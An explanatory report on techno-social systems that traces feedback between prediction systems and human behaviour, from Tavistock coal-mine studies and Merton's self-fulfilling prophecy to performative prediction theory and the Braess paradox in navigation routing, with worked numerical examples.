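# Techno-social systems: how information systems that act on the world change the behaviour they were built to serve

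## What is a techno-social system?

A techno-social system is a technical infrastructure and the people who drive and use it, treated as one system because each shapes the other. Examples include road traffic with navigation apps, the Internet, social media platforms and the stock exchanges on which computer programs trade. The technical part consists of information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, networks, sensors and the services that run on them. Explaining how such a system behaves requires studying both the ICT and the people, because the load on a network or a road depends on what people choose to do, and the software influences those choices.

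The influence is strongest where the ICT acts on the world as well as observing it. For example, a navigation service sends drivers down a particular road, which changes the traffic it will measure an hour later. Researchers in physics, computer science and sociology have described this feedback under several names.

### Forecasting weather and forecasting people

The term in its present sense comes from complexity science, the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that no single part has. *Predicting the Behavior of Techno-Social Systems* (Vespignani, 2009), an article in *Science*, describes large physical infrastructures, such as transport systems and power grids, that sit within a dense web of communication and computing networks. In this description, human behaviour drives how the whole system works and grows.

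Vespignani, a physicist, asked why forecasters can project the path of a hurricane but not that of the next pandemic. Part of the reason is that they know less about human behaviour than about the weather. Meteorologists start from the physical laws of fluids and gases, and they have satellite images of the turbulence. In 2009 nobody had comparable measurements of how people move around the world or how the sense of danger spreads through a population. Vespignani was optimistic about closing this gap, and pointed to a study that had followed 100,000 people for six months through their mobile phones.

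The other obstacle, which Vespignani called the toughest challenge, is that in social systems "the predictions themselves are part of the system dynamic." More data would not remove it. Forecasting a storm does not change its course, but people who hear that an epidemic is coming may stay at home, and the epidemic then turns out smaller than forecast.

San Miguel, Johnson and colleagues (2012) noted in *Challenges in Complex Systems Science* that a weather forecast becomes less accurate over time even when the model is perfect, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow. A prediction about society can also fail because people react to it, or come true only because somebody acted on it. Abundant data has not removed this difficulty. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, a manifesto for the quantitative study of collective behaviour, still count it among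 the main reasons why the methods of physics are hard to apply to human affairs.

### The older root: coal mines

The idea that people and machinery form one system is older than the Internet. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, traced it to 1949, when the Tavistock Institute in London was studying the British coal industry. Productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, miners were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent.

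The machinery had come with a new way of organising work. Previously, small teams had dug short stretches of coal and done every task themselves. Under the mechanised "longwall" method, the men spread out along a very long face and worked in three shifts, each man with one job. Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the effects in a 1951 article. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, an episode of the Talking About Organizations podcast on that article, they found that teams could no longer see the whole task, and that morale problems, quarrels and mutual blame followed.

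Trist and Bamforth had also seen an alternative. In the Haighmoor seam, miners had formed groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves, with high output and few accidents. The regional coal board feared losing managerial control, stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 article. The field's founding paper therefore describes the problem but not the solution Trist and Bamforth had in mind.

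Trist, Higgin and colleagues later published figures from the Durham coalfield in *Alternative Work Organizations*. They compared two coal faces that were in the same seam at neighbouring pits and used the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and its own pay. On the other, 41 men formed a single group, rotated among the tasks and shared one payment equally. The men on the divided face missed 20.0 per cent of shifts, against 8.2 per cent for the single group. A quarter of working time on the divided face went on extra work that one group had created for another, for instance by leaving coal for the next shift to clear.

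Output was 3.5 tons per man per shift on the divided face and 5.3 on the single group's face, where the seam was thicker. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated output relative to what each face could have produced at full efficiency, which was 67 per cent for the divided face and 95 per cent for the single group's. Less efficient haulage on the divided face accounts for some of that gap. The study also compared only two faces, and the men were not randomly assigned to them. Still, the differences in absence and wasted time are too large to be explained by a few extra inches of coal.

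Trist concluded that performance depends on the fit between the social and technical arrangements, so it is a mistake to design the machinery first and fit the people in afterwards. Writers since then have used the word "socio-technical" loosely, and Baxter, in *Socio-technical Systems*, lists the lack of an agreed definition among the field's unresolved problems. For this report, the important difference between socio-technical and techno-social systems is that the machinery in a techno-social system also adapts. A coal conveyor ran the same way whatever the miners did, while a modern recommendation system changes its own behaviour in response to its users, often many times a day.

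### FuturICT and the blurred boundary

FuturICT (2012), a proposal for a very large European grant, gives the plainest account of this mutual adaptation. It criticises earlier research for treating ICT and society as separate systems with a clean interface between them, and argues that this boundary no longer exists. For example, a driver with a phone on the dashboard both uses the traffic map and supplies data to it.

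On this account, people and technology adapt to each other. People develop habits and skills that suit the technology around them, while alternative designs compete for users and the ones that fit human habits survive. The proposal borrows this language from evolutionary biology. It is rather general and does not predict how fast either side adapts or which one gives way, but it does explain why a model of the technology alone will go out of date.

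Helbing (2011), the project's scientific coordinator, noted in *FuturICT* that computers, smartphones and software agents increasingly make decisions based on an internal picture of the world and expectations about its future, much as people do. He called the resulting networks "artificial social systems" and expected them to suffer from social problems such as poor coordination, instability and conflicts of interest. He complained that engineers did not usually test what happens when the components interact.

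The project aimed to join ICT, complexity science and social science in a single programme centred on a planned simulator of society, and to develop new design principles for ICT. Steven Bishop, a mathematician at University College London, coordinated it. By 2012 it had about 2,000 supporters and offers of matching funds worth more than €90 million. It applied for a place in the European Commission's "flagship" scheme, whose winners were each to receive about €1 billion over ten years.

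According to Science|Business' *Two biggest research projects in EU history get €2B go-ahead* (2013), the Commission received 21 proposals after its July 2010 call and cut them to six. Each finalist received around €1.5 million to work out a full plan, and a panel of 25 experts assessed the plans from October 2012. On 28 January 2013 the Commission chose a graphene project and the Human Brain Project, as *Flagships of Science*, a notice on the Commission's research portal CORDIS, confirms. FuturICT and the other three losing finalists could apply for ordinary European research money, but the Commission reserved none for them.

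Helbing's explanation, in Swissinfo's *Big data sociology, a trend for the future?*, was that the idea was slightly ahead of its time and that its rivals had longer records, with a Nobel Prize for graphene and ten years of earlier research for the brain project. Bishop regretted not finding a story clear enough to convince everyone, and thought the press had focused on the possible misuse of data. About a year after the decision, Helbing said the project was still alive, with participants in 25 countries, but he knew of no funding scheme that could pay for the full plan.

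### The loop, step by step

After the bid ended, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, including Vespignani, gave the idea a newer name and a narrower focus in *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023). They define "human-AI coevolution" as the process in which people and learning algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main case is the recommender, software that suggests a video, a product or a route. Users' choices become training data, the trained recommender influences their next choices, and those choices become training data in turn.

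Librarians and television advertisements have long influenced choices too. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that AI-based recommenders magnify the effect because they are everywhere, persuasive and fast, take part in an enormous number of interactions, and record what they suggested and what people then did. The record and the speed probably matter most for the feedback loop, since together they let a company retrain the system on its own effects with little human oversight.

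In general, a techno-social system senses what people do, builds a model from the data, and uses the model to act. People adapt to its actions. The system then senses again, now measuring behaviour it has already altered.

A heating control that learns a household's habits creates a feedback loop simple enough to trace in full. Suppose that motion sensors show the family going to bed at 23:00. Each week, the control assumes that the family will go to bed at the same time as last week and, to save fuel, turns the heating down half an hour before then. The living room cools, so the family goes to bed earlier, say halfway between the time the heating goes down and its natural bedtime of 23:00. With these invented figures, the times change as follows.

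| Week | Heating turns down | Family goes to bed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sensing only) | – | 23:00 |
| 1 | 22:30 | 22:45 |
| 2 | 22:15 | 22:38 |
| 3 | 22:08 | 22:34 |
| After many weeks | 22:00 | 22:30 |

The earlier bedtime is an unintended outcome, an effect that the control's designers neither aimed at nor allowed for. The extra work that the divided groups of miners made for one another was also an unintended outcome.

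If the device had only displayed its estimate on a screen, the family would have heated the house as it liked, and the sensors would have kept recording what it did there. A display can change behaviour too, as Vespignani's epidemic forecasts do, but only if someone reads it and decides to respond. When the device controls the heating itself, its estimate leads to a cold room without anyone making that decision, and the sensors no longer collect any evidence of when the family would go to bed in a warm house.

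### Feedback and equilibrium

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output changes its next input. An ordinary thermostat has damping feedback, which works against a disturbance. When the room cools, the boiler starts and brings the temperature back to its setting. The bedtime loop has amplifying feedback, because each early night leads the control to turn the heating down earlier, which leads to an even earlier night.

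Amplifying feedback does not always grow without limit. Let *e* be the number of minutes by which the family's bedtime has moved earlier than 23:00. The heating goes down *e* + 30 minutes before 23:00, and the family gives up a share *a* of that time (one half in the table), so the next week's value of *e* is *a* × (*e* + 30). Bedtime stops moving when the two values are equal, at *e* = 30*a* / (1 − *a*). This is an equilibrium, a point at which another turn of the loop changes nothing. With *a* at one half, the family eventually goes to bed 30 minutes early, twice the shift of the first week. With *a* at 0.8, it goes to bed two hours early. If *a* is 1, so that the family goes to bed as soon as the heating drops, there is no equilibrium and bedtime moves half an hour earlier every week.

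In practice, somebody would get up and turn the heating back on. The designer can choose whether the control treats this as evidence that the family is still awake. If it does, the control has a source of damping feedback.

Vespignani relied on equilibrium in a similar way. The article suggests that in normal times behaviour and infrastructure settle into a stationary state, and that forecasters can use data from that state until a catastrophe drives the system out of it. The heating example shows a weakness in this reliance. At equilibrium the control estimates a bedtime of 22:30 and the family goes to bed at 22:30, so its estimates are perfect, and no one can tell from them that the control itself has moved the bedtime.

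### Experiments and effect sizes

To find that out, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without the control. The standard method is a randomised experiment. The researcher could toss a coin for each of 400 homes, give the learning control to those that come up heads and a fixed heating schedule to the rest, and then compare average bedtimes. Because only chance decides which home gets which device, the two groups should be alike in everything else, apart from accidental differences that shrink as the number of homes grows. The Durham comparison was not randomised, so Trist and colleagues had to adjust for the thickness of the coal.

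Researchers often report the result in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely a quantity varies, and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If bedtimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, about two thirds of homes lie within an hour of the average. A control that moves bedtime forward by 15 minutes has an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which would put the average home with the device ahead of about 60 per cent of the homes without it. This unit is useful for outcomes with no natural scale, such as how warmly someone feels towards a political party.

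For a system with feedback, the size of the measured effect also depends on how long the trial runs. In the invented household, the shift is 15 minutes (0.25 standard deviations) if the trial ends after one week, and 30 minutes (0.5 standard deviations) if it runs until the feedback loop has settled.

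## How can a system change the thing it predicts?

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's response to it makes it come true, as happened with the heating control's estimate of bedtime, and self-defeating if their response makes it wrong. Sociologists and economists argued about both long before companies trained software on behavioural data. Since 2020, computer scientists have turned those arguments into a mathematical theory of systems that predict, act and then learn from the result.

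### Bank runs and strikebreakers

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary American bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour that it is not leads some depositors to withdraw their money, their queue alarms others, and within two days the bank has failed. The rumour caused the collapse it described, and those who spread it can cite the collapse as proof that they were right from the start. Merton called this a "reign of error".

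The article's main subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and shut out of the unions took jobs with employers whose regular staff were on strike. The unionists took this as confirmation of their belief. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, and pointed out that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted them. Those industries may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison supports his claim but doesn't prove it. It is still the right kind of comparison, because unionists could not have discovered their mistake by looking only at industries that excluded Black workers.

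Merton mentioned the opposite case, a prediction that makes itself false, in a footnote. He called it a "suicidal prophecy" and did not discuss it further. Vespignani's example is an epidemic forecast that keeps people at home, so that fewer of them are infected than it predicted.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrowed the definition. The belief must cause the behaviour that makes it true, and at least some of the people involved must wrongly think that their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, but they know this, so Biggs does not count it as a prophecy. The test for causation is whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Biggs doubts that all of Merton's examples pass. Merton wrote that white Americans underfunded Black schools because they believed Black children to be less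 able, and then cited the poor results as evidence. If that belief was only an excuse for hostility, correcting it would not have changed the outcome.

### Can a published forecast still come true?

Economists worried more about self-defeating forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

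In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished a private prediction, which cannot affect events, from a public one, which can. They studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers react to the published price forecast. Herbert Simon separately studied election polls that year, where some voters join the leading side and others rally to the underdog.

Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, but loses half a point for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50. If a pollster correctly estimates the 60 per cent and publishes it, the candidate will get 55. If the pollster instead publishes 56.7 per cent, the candidate will get 56.7, so the forecast will have changed the result and still be correct.

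A graph shows why such a number must exist. The published forecast runs along the bottom and the actual result up the side, both from 0 to 100. Forecast and result are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of actual results starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal. Mathematicians call the meeting point a fixed point, a value that the loop returns unchanged. The equilibrium of the bedtime loop is also a fixed point.

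The proof requires only that the result stays within bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, and it does not show where the fixed point is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a forecaster would have to know the whole response, including how far the public believes the forecast, and might never learn it. The paper also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild, in which the price of a farm product swings from period to period. The swings die away if the published forecast is exactly right; otherwise the market never settles.

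Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct version. I think these claims conflict less than they appear to, because a single price or vote share is a much easier target than an uncertain economy.

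Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera's model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast, such as one of a bank run, can come true even when the forecaster had no correct private prediction.

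### Policies and pricing formulas

A model can also change behaviour if a powerful institution acts on it, even when nobody publishes its forecasts. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The models summarised how people had behaved under past policies. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the relationships the models describe.

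The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose past data show low unemployment in years of high inflation, so a government lets prices rise to create jobs. Once firms and workers expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, groups this "Lucas critique" with Morgenstern's problem.

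The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a case in which traders' use of a model moved market prices closer to the model's. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option, a contract that gives the right to buy or sell a share later at a set price. An options exchange opened in Chicago that year, and prices there at first fitted the formula rather poorly. Traders began to carry printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor and to buy and sell options whose prices differed from them, and the fit improved. It worsened again after the stock market crash of October 1987.

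MacKenzie called the improving fit "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes. Biggs treats the term as another name for the self-fulfilling prophecy, but concedes that people who act on a theory may partly understand their own role in making it true. It is also hard to prove from prices alone that the printed sheets improved the fit, because trading became cheaper and the market busier in the same years, and those changes could have improved it anyway.

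### Models that retrain on their own effects

Standard machine learning theory has long assumed that data come from a fixed source that no model can influence. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt dropped that assumption and named their framework performative prediction. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative" utterance such as "I apologise" carries out an act rather than describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

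In this framework, unlike in the work of 1954, the model makes a separate prediction for each person from that person's data, and its use can change those data as well as the outcome. The framework covers bank customers who alter their finances to get a better credit score, an instance of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Predictions can also change outcomes without anyone manipulating their data. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of drivers leaving a concert who all take the route with the shortest predicted time and so congest it. The same kind of loop arises when police patrols record more crime wherever a model sends them, and when language models are trained on text that earlier models wrote.

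A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map *D* gives the data that would result from using each possible model, so *D*(θ) is the pattern of behaviour people show when θ is in use. The loss is a penalty for each wrong prediction, and the risk is the average loss. Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the risk of model θ on data collected while model φ was in use.

A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on *D*(θ), the data that using θ produces. It is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, *D*(θ)), where each model is judged on the data that its own use produces. An optimal model never has a higher risk on its own data than a stable model has on its own, but neither property implies the other.

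A company can easily check whether a model is stable by fitting a new model to data collected while the old one is in use and seeing whether the two match. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data contradicts it. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because data collected under one model do not show how people would behave under another.

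### A forecast for the beach

Suppose a town posts a forecast of θ visitors to its beach each Saturday. Without a forecast, 6,000 people would come on average, and each visitor in the forecast deters *b* real ones, so on average 6,000 − *b*θ people come. The town measures error as the squared difference between forecast and count, and retrains in the simplest way, by posting last Saturday's count as the new forecast.

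| Saturday | Forecast, *b* = 0.5 | Visitors | Forecast, *b* = 1.2 | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 2,400 | 3,120 |
| 3 | 4,500 | 3,750 | 3,120 | 2,256 |
| 4 | 3,750 | 4,125 | 2,256 | 3,293 |
| 5 | 4,125 | 3,938 | 3,293 | 2,049 |

With *b* at 0.5 the forecasts settle at 4,000, and 4,000 people come. With *b* at 1.2 a correct forecast also exists, at about 2,727, as the 1954 argument implies. The town starts close to it, but each swing is 1.2 times as large as the one before. On the thirteenth Saturday a forecast of 5,159 leaves the beach empty, and after that it is full one week and empty the next.

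### Why retraining settles or fails to

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges under three assumptions:

- The loss is strongly convex with constant γ. Plotted against the model's parameters, the loss forms a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere, so there is one best model and the loss climbs steadily on either side of it.
- The loss is smooth with constant β. If an observation changes by one unit, the slope of the bowl changes by at most β.
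- The distribution map has sensitivity ε. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, measured as the average distance by which one would have to shift the observations to turn the old pattern into the new one.

The proof starts with a change of one unit in the model, which moves the data by at most ε and so changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point, which is the retrained model, then moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, meaning ε is below γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. There is then exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

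For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1. The beach's sensitivity is *b*, so the condition becomes *b* < 1. If *b* is 0.5, the forecast is 2,000 away from the stable value on the first Saturday, then 1,000, 500 and 250 away on the next three.

The sensitivity assumption is the most likely to fail in practice. Doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk passes a threshold, and schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can then determine whether someone gets treatment or help, causing a jump in the outcome.

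In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) repeat an example from the 2020 work that can be scaled up to fit the beach. Suppose that all 6,000 people come if the forecast is 3,000 or lower, and nobody comes if it is higher. No forecast is then stable, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 6,000 forever. The performatively optimal forecast is 3,000, which is wrong by 3,000 every Saturday, but every other forecast is wrong by more.

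### Predicting and steering

A model can achieve low risk by fitting the world as it is, or by changing the world so that its predictions fit better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and split a model's risk into a part for each. In the beach example with *b* at 0.5, suppose a forecast of 6,000 has drawn 3,000 people. Compared with that Saturday's count, a new forecast of 3,000 is perfect and one of 4,000 is wrong by 1,000. But if the town posts the forecast of 3,000, 4,500 people come and it is wrong by 1,500, whereas if it posts the forecast of 4,000, exactly 4,000 come. The forecast of 4,000 does better because steering more than makes up for its poorer fit to past data.

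In this case, the same forecast serves both steering and accuracy. The two goals conflict once the town cares how many people come. Suppose the beach has room for 3,000. The town can get exactly 3,000 visitors by posting a forecast of 6,000, which controls the crowd as intended even though it is twice the true number.

The deception would probably not last. The basic framework assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first they had seen, but beachgoers who find half the predicted crowd every week will start to give the forecast less weight. If *b* falls to 0.25, a forecast of 6,000 draws 4,500 people. A town that wants 3,000 visitors and an honest forecast has to change something other than the forecast. If a parking charge cut the number who would come without any forecast from 6,000 to 4,500, then with *b* at 0.5 the town could forecast 3,000 people and 3,000 would come.

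A forecaster can sometimes steer an outcome without publishing a false forecast. Suppose a trusted agency publishes the probability that a bank like Merton's will survive the year, and depositors follow it so closely that the bank survives with exactly that probability. If the agency publishes 50 per cent for many such banks, half of them survive, and if it publishes 100 per cent, all of them do. Both forecasts are correct and stable, so accuracy in this sense gives the agency no reason to prefer the one that saves the banks. However, the average squared error is zero for the 100 per cent forecast and 0.25 for the 50 per cent forecast, the largest possible in this example.

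Perdomo proved that this problem is general. The 2025 paper first shows how to find a forecast that comes true, a question the 1954 proofs left open. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time, including within chosen subgroups of people. Existing algorithms stay calibrated on average even when an opponent sees each prediction before choosing the outcome, and a public that reacts to forecasts cannot make the task harder than such an opponent can. Running one of these algorithms for many rounds and then picking at random among the prediction rules it produced therefore gives forecasts that are calibrated on average however people respond. The result covers only predictions that change outcomes without changing the personal data they are based on.

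The same paper shows that a forecaster can pass every such test and still have the highest possible risk, as the agency does when it publishes 50 per cent. As with the heating control, no one could detect the forecaster's influence from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

How much a forecaster can change behaviour depends on its reach, as Morgenstern saw when he compared a monopoly forecast with several competing ones. If only one beachgoer in five reads the town's forecast, *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and 5,400 people still go to the beach after the false forecast of 6,000. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure of this influence called performative power, the largest average change that a firm can cause in people's data by changing its algorithm. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, being able to personalise predictions increases it, and two firms with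 interchangeable services have none. Real services are seldom interchangeable, so the last result probably understates the power of large platforms that have competitors.

### Stability without restrictions

Until recently, guarantees of stability mostly required the system's effects on the data to be weak and smooth. Farina and Perdomo removed that restriction in 2026 by letting the system choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

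Farina and Perdomo's method relies on regret, the difference between the total loss of a sequence of models and that of the best single model in hindsight. For a "no-regret" algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever data arrive, including data the models themselves have influenced. They proved that a system which picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced is stable up to the average regret, for any distribution map.

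One simple no-regret method for squared error fits each new model to the whole record instead of only the latest data. On the beach with *b* at 1.2, a town that again starts from 3,000 and posts the average of all past counts forecasts 2,400, 2,760, 2,736 and 2,731, and the growing swings disappear. On the beach where everyone comes or nobody does, a town that starts from 6,000 and uses the same method forecasts 0, 3,000, 4,000, 3,000, 3,600, 3,000 and 3,429. The forecasts approach 3,000, and no fixed number would have done noticeably better on the record. Although the crowd still switches between 6,000 and nobody, the mixture is stable in the sense of the theorem, which concerns only how well the models fit.

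Randomising also avoids a computational difficulty. When the response is smooth and the loss is well behaved, a single stable model exists even if effects are strong. But Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding it can be as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Trying out many models can be slow because systems may release new models far less often than they collect data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With the no-regret method and a general convex loss, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many releases. Their new algorithm repeatedly cuts the space of possible models in two, and halving the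 permitted error adds only about *d* releases, where *d* is the number of parameters. They proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when the permitted error is small.

Where the three assumptions from 2020 hold, the average of the models in the new mixture is a stable model, so it can replace the random choice among them. This works even when εβ/γ is exactly 1. When *b* is 1, plain retraining from 6,000 alternates between 6,000 and 0 forever, while the average of the mixture is close to the stable forecast of 3,000.

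The number of releases needed still grows with *d*. A model with 1,000 parameters would need thousands of releases, which would take many decades at a few dozen a year. Modern recommendation systems are far larger. For now the result is practical only for small models, or for systems that can test new versions much more often.

### Stable for whom?

The 2020 framework assumes a single predictor and people who don't remember its past predictions. In practice, systems interact, as when several navigation services send drivers onto the same roads, and people remember how past forecasts turned out. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to several predictors at once and to data that depend on every model used so far. The guarantee is still only for low prediction error in hindsight. It doesn't establish whether traffic flows better, or whether the data have changed for reasons unrelated to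 the model, a possibility the basic theory leaves out.

A stable model need not be good for anyone, either. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Suppose that 8 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the basic rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to push another 0.6 per cent of the group into default. If the bank first predicts 8 per cent, 12.8 per cent default. After it retrains the model and raises its rates, 15.7 per cent default. Predictions and defaults eventually settle at 20 per cent, where the model is exactly right every year. An analyst who compared the first and final models on accuracy alone would choose the final one, even though seven more borrowers in every hundred default under it.

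## What happens when many drivers follow the same route advice?

Drivers who respond to the same advice also slow one another down, so a route can be the best choice for each of them and still slow traffic across the whole city. Traffic researchers knew about this problem long before navigation apps existed.

### User equilibrium and system optimum

In 1952 J. G. Wardrop distinguished two ways traffic can spread over a road network. In a user equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching route. In a system optimum, the total travel time of all drivers is as low as possible. Drivers who choose for themselves tend towards a user equilibrium, because each considers their own delay but not the delay they cause the drivers behind them.

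Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a wide road, which always takes 10 minutes, or a narrow one, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 10 minutes there. If half of them took the wide road, the narrow one would take 5 minutes and the average trip would fall to 7.5 minutes.

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make a user equilibrium worse for every driver. In the standard example of Braess's paradox, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 =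 65 minutes.

Now suppose the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it needs about 40 minutes, 20 on each of the two crowded roads. Others follow, and the crowded roads slow down. Once all 4,000 drivers use the link, the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, since going back to an old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Everyone would save 15 minutes if the city closed the link.

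Closing roads seems to have eased traffic in real cities too. Traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed an urban expressway, and a new road scheme in Stuttgart brought no improvement until the city closed part of it. These cases are weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because some people stop making a trip when a road closes, which also shortens the queues.

### A shortcut that only some drivers know

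Telling drivers about an existing road can have the same effect as building one. Suppose the link from A to B has always existed, but most drivers don't know about it. Drivers who know about it use it, and the rest split evenly between the two old routes.

| Drivers who know the link | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
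| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

The informed drivers are always quicker than the others. The average trip is shortest when 500 drivers know about the link, which is the system optimum for this network. With 1,000, the average is back at 65 minutes, because the informed drivers save 15 minutes each and the other 3,000 lose 5 each. When more than 2,500 drivers know about the link, even they take longer than the 65 minutes everyone took when nobody knew about it.

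In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) studied such cases in general. In their model, each group of drivers knows only some of the roads, and each driver takes the quickest route they know. An informational Braess paradox occurs when learning about more roads makes a group's own trips longer. If 1,000 drivers already know the link and an app tells the other 3,000, those 3,000 go from 70 minutes to 80, and none of them would save time by deleting the app alone.

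The paradox cannot occur on some road layouts, whatever the travel times. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that these are the networks in which every route has at least one stretch of road that no other route uses, and chains of such networks joined end to end. The Braess network fails this test if drivers can use the link in both directions, because the route from Start through B and then A to End has no road of its own. Few real networks pass, so they conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. They proved that each of the other networks would produce the paradox under some set of travel times, but did not show how often real travel times do so. The full result covers only trips that share one origin and one destination.

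### A service that measures its own effects

These calculations compare settled states, but a navigation service may keep traffic from ever settling. Each recommendation changes the speeds that the service measures next. This feedback loop resembles the retraining described in the previous section, but it can repeat within minutes.

Old data can keep such a loop from settling. Suppose two identical roads lead into a city and 1,000 drivers set out every ten minutes. Traffic flows best when 500 take each road, but an accident, since cleared, pushed 700 of one group onto Road 1. For each new group, the service starts from the previous group's split and moves the surplus it measured on Road 1 (the drivers above 500) to Road 2. In the table, "fresh" data describe the group that has just left, and "old" data describe the group before it.

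| Group | Road 1, fresh data | Road 1, old data | Road 1, old data, half the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 2 | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 600 |
| 4 | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| 5 | 500 | 300 | 450 |
| 6 | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| 7 | 500 | 700 | 475 |

With fresh data, the service removes the surplus at once. With data ten minutes old, it moves 200 drivers off Road 1 to correct a surplus it has already removed, and traffic swings between the roads indefinitely. If the service makes half the correction each time, the swings die out. It could also keep count of the drivers it has already redirected, but then it would have to know how many follow its advice and what rival services are recommending.

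Strong reactions can destabilise traffic even when the data are perfect. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, modelled several parallel roads with a constant inflow of drivers who gradually shift towards the road with the shortest announced time. Traffic near its free-flowing equilibrium is guaranteed to return to it if the announced times do not rise too steeply as the roads fill. The steepest slope that guarantees this halves if either the inflow or the drivers' responsiveness doubles. Traffic may still be stable above this limit.

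Garjani and colleagues also worked through an example with five roads. When the service announced true travel times and drivers reacted strongly to small differences, so many chose the quickest road that it became congested. They propose announcing inaccurate times, chosen to lower total travel time while staying reasonably close to the true ones. In one of their solutions, the service announces a time of 6 for the quickest road, which would take about 3.8 by their formula. Regular commuters would surely notice, as the beachgoers did when the town overstated its forecast.

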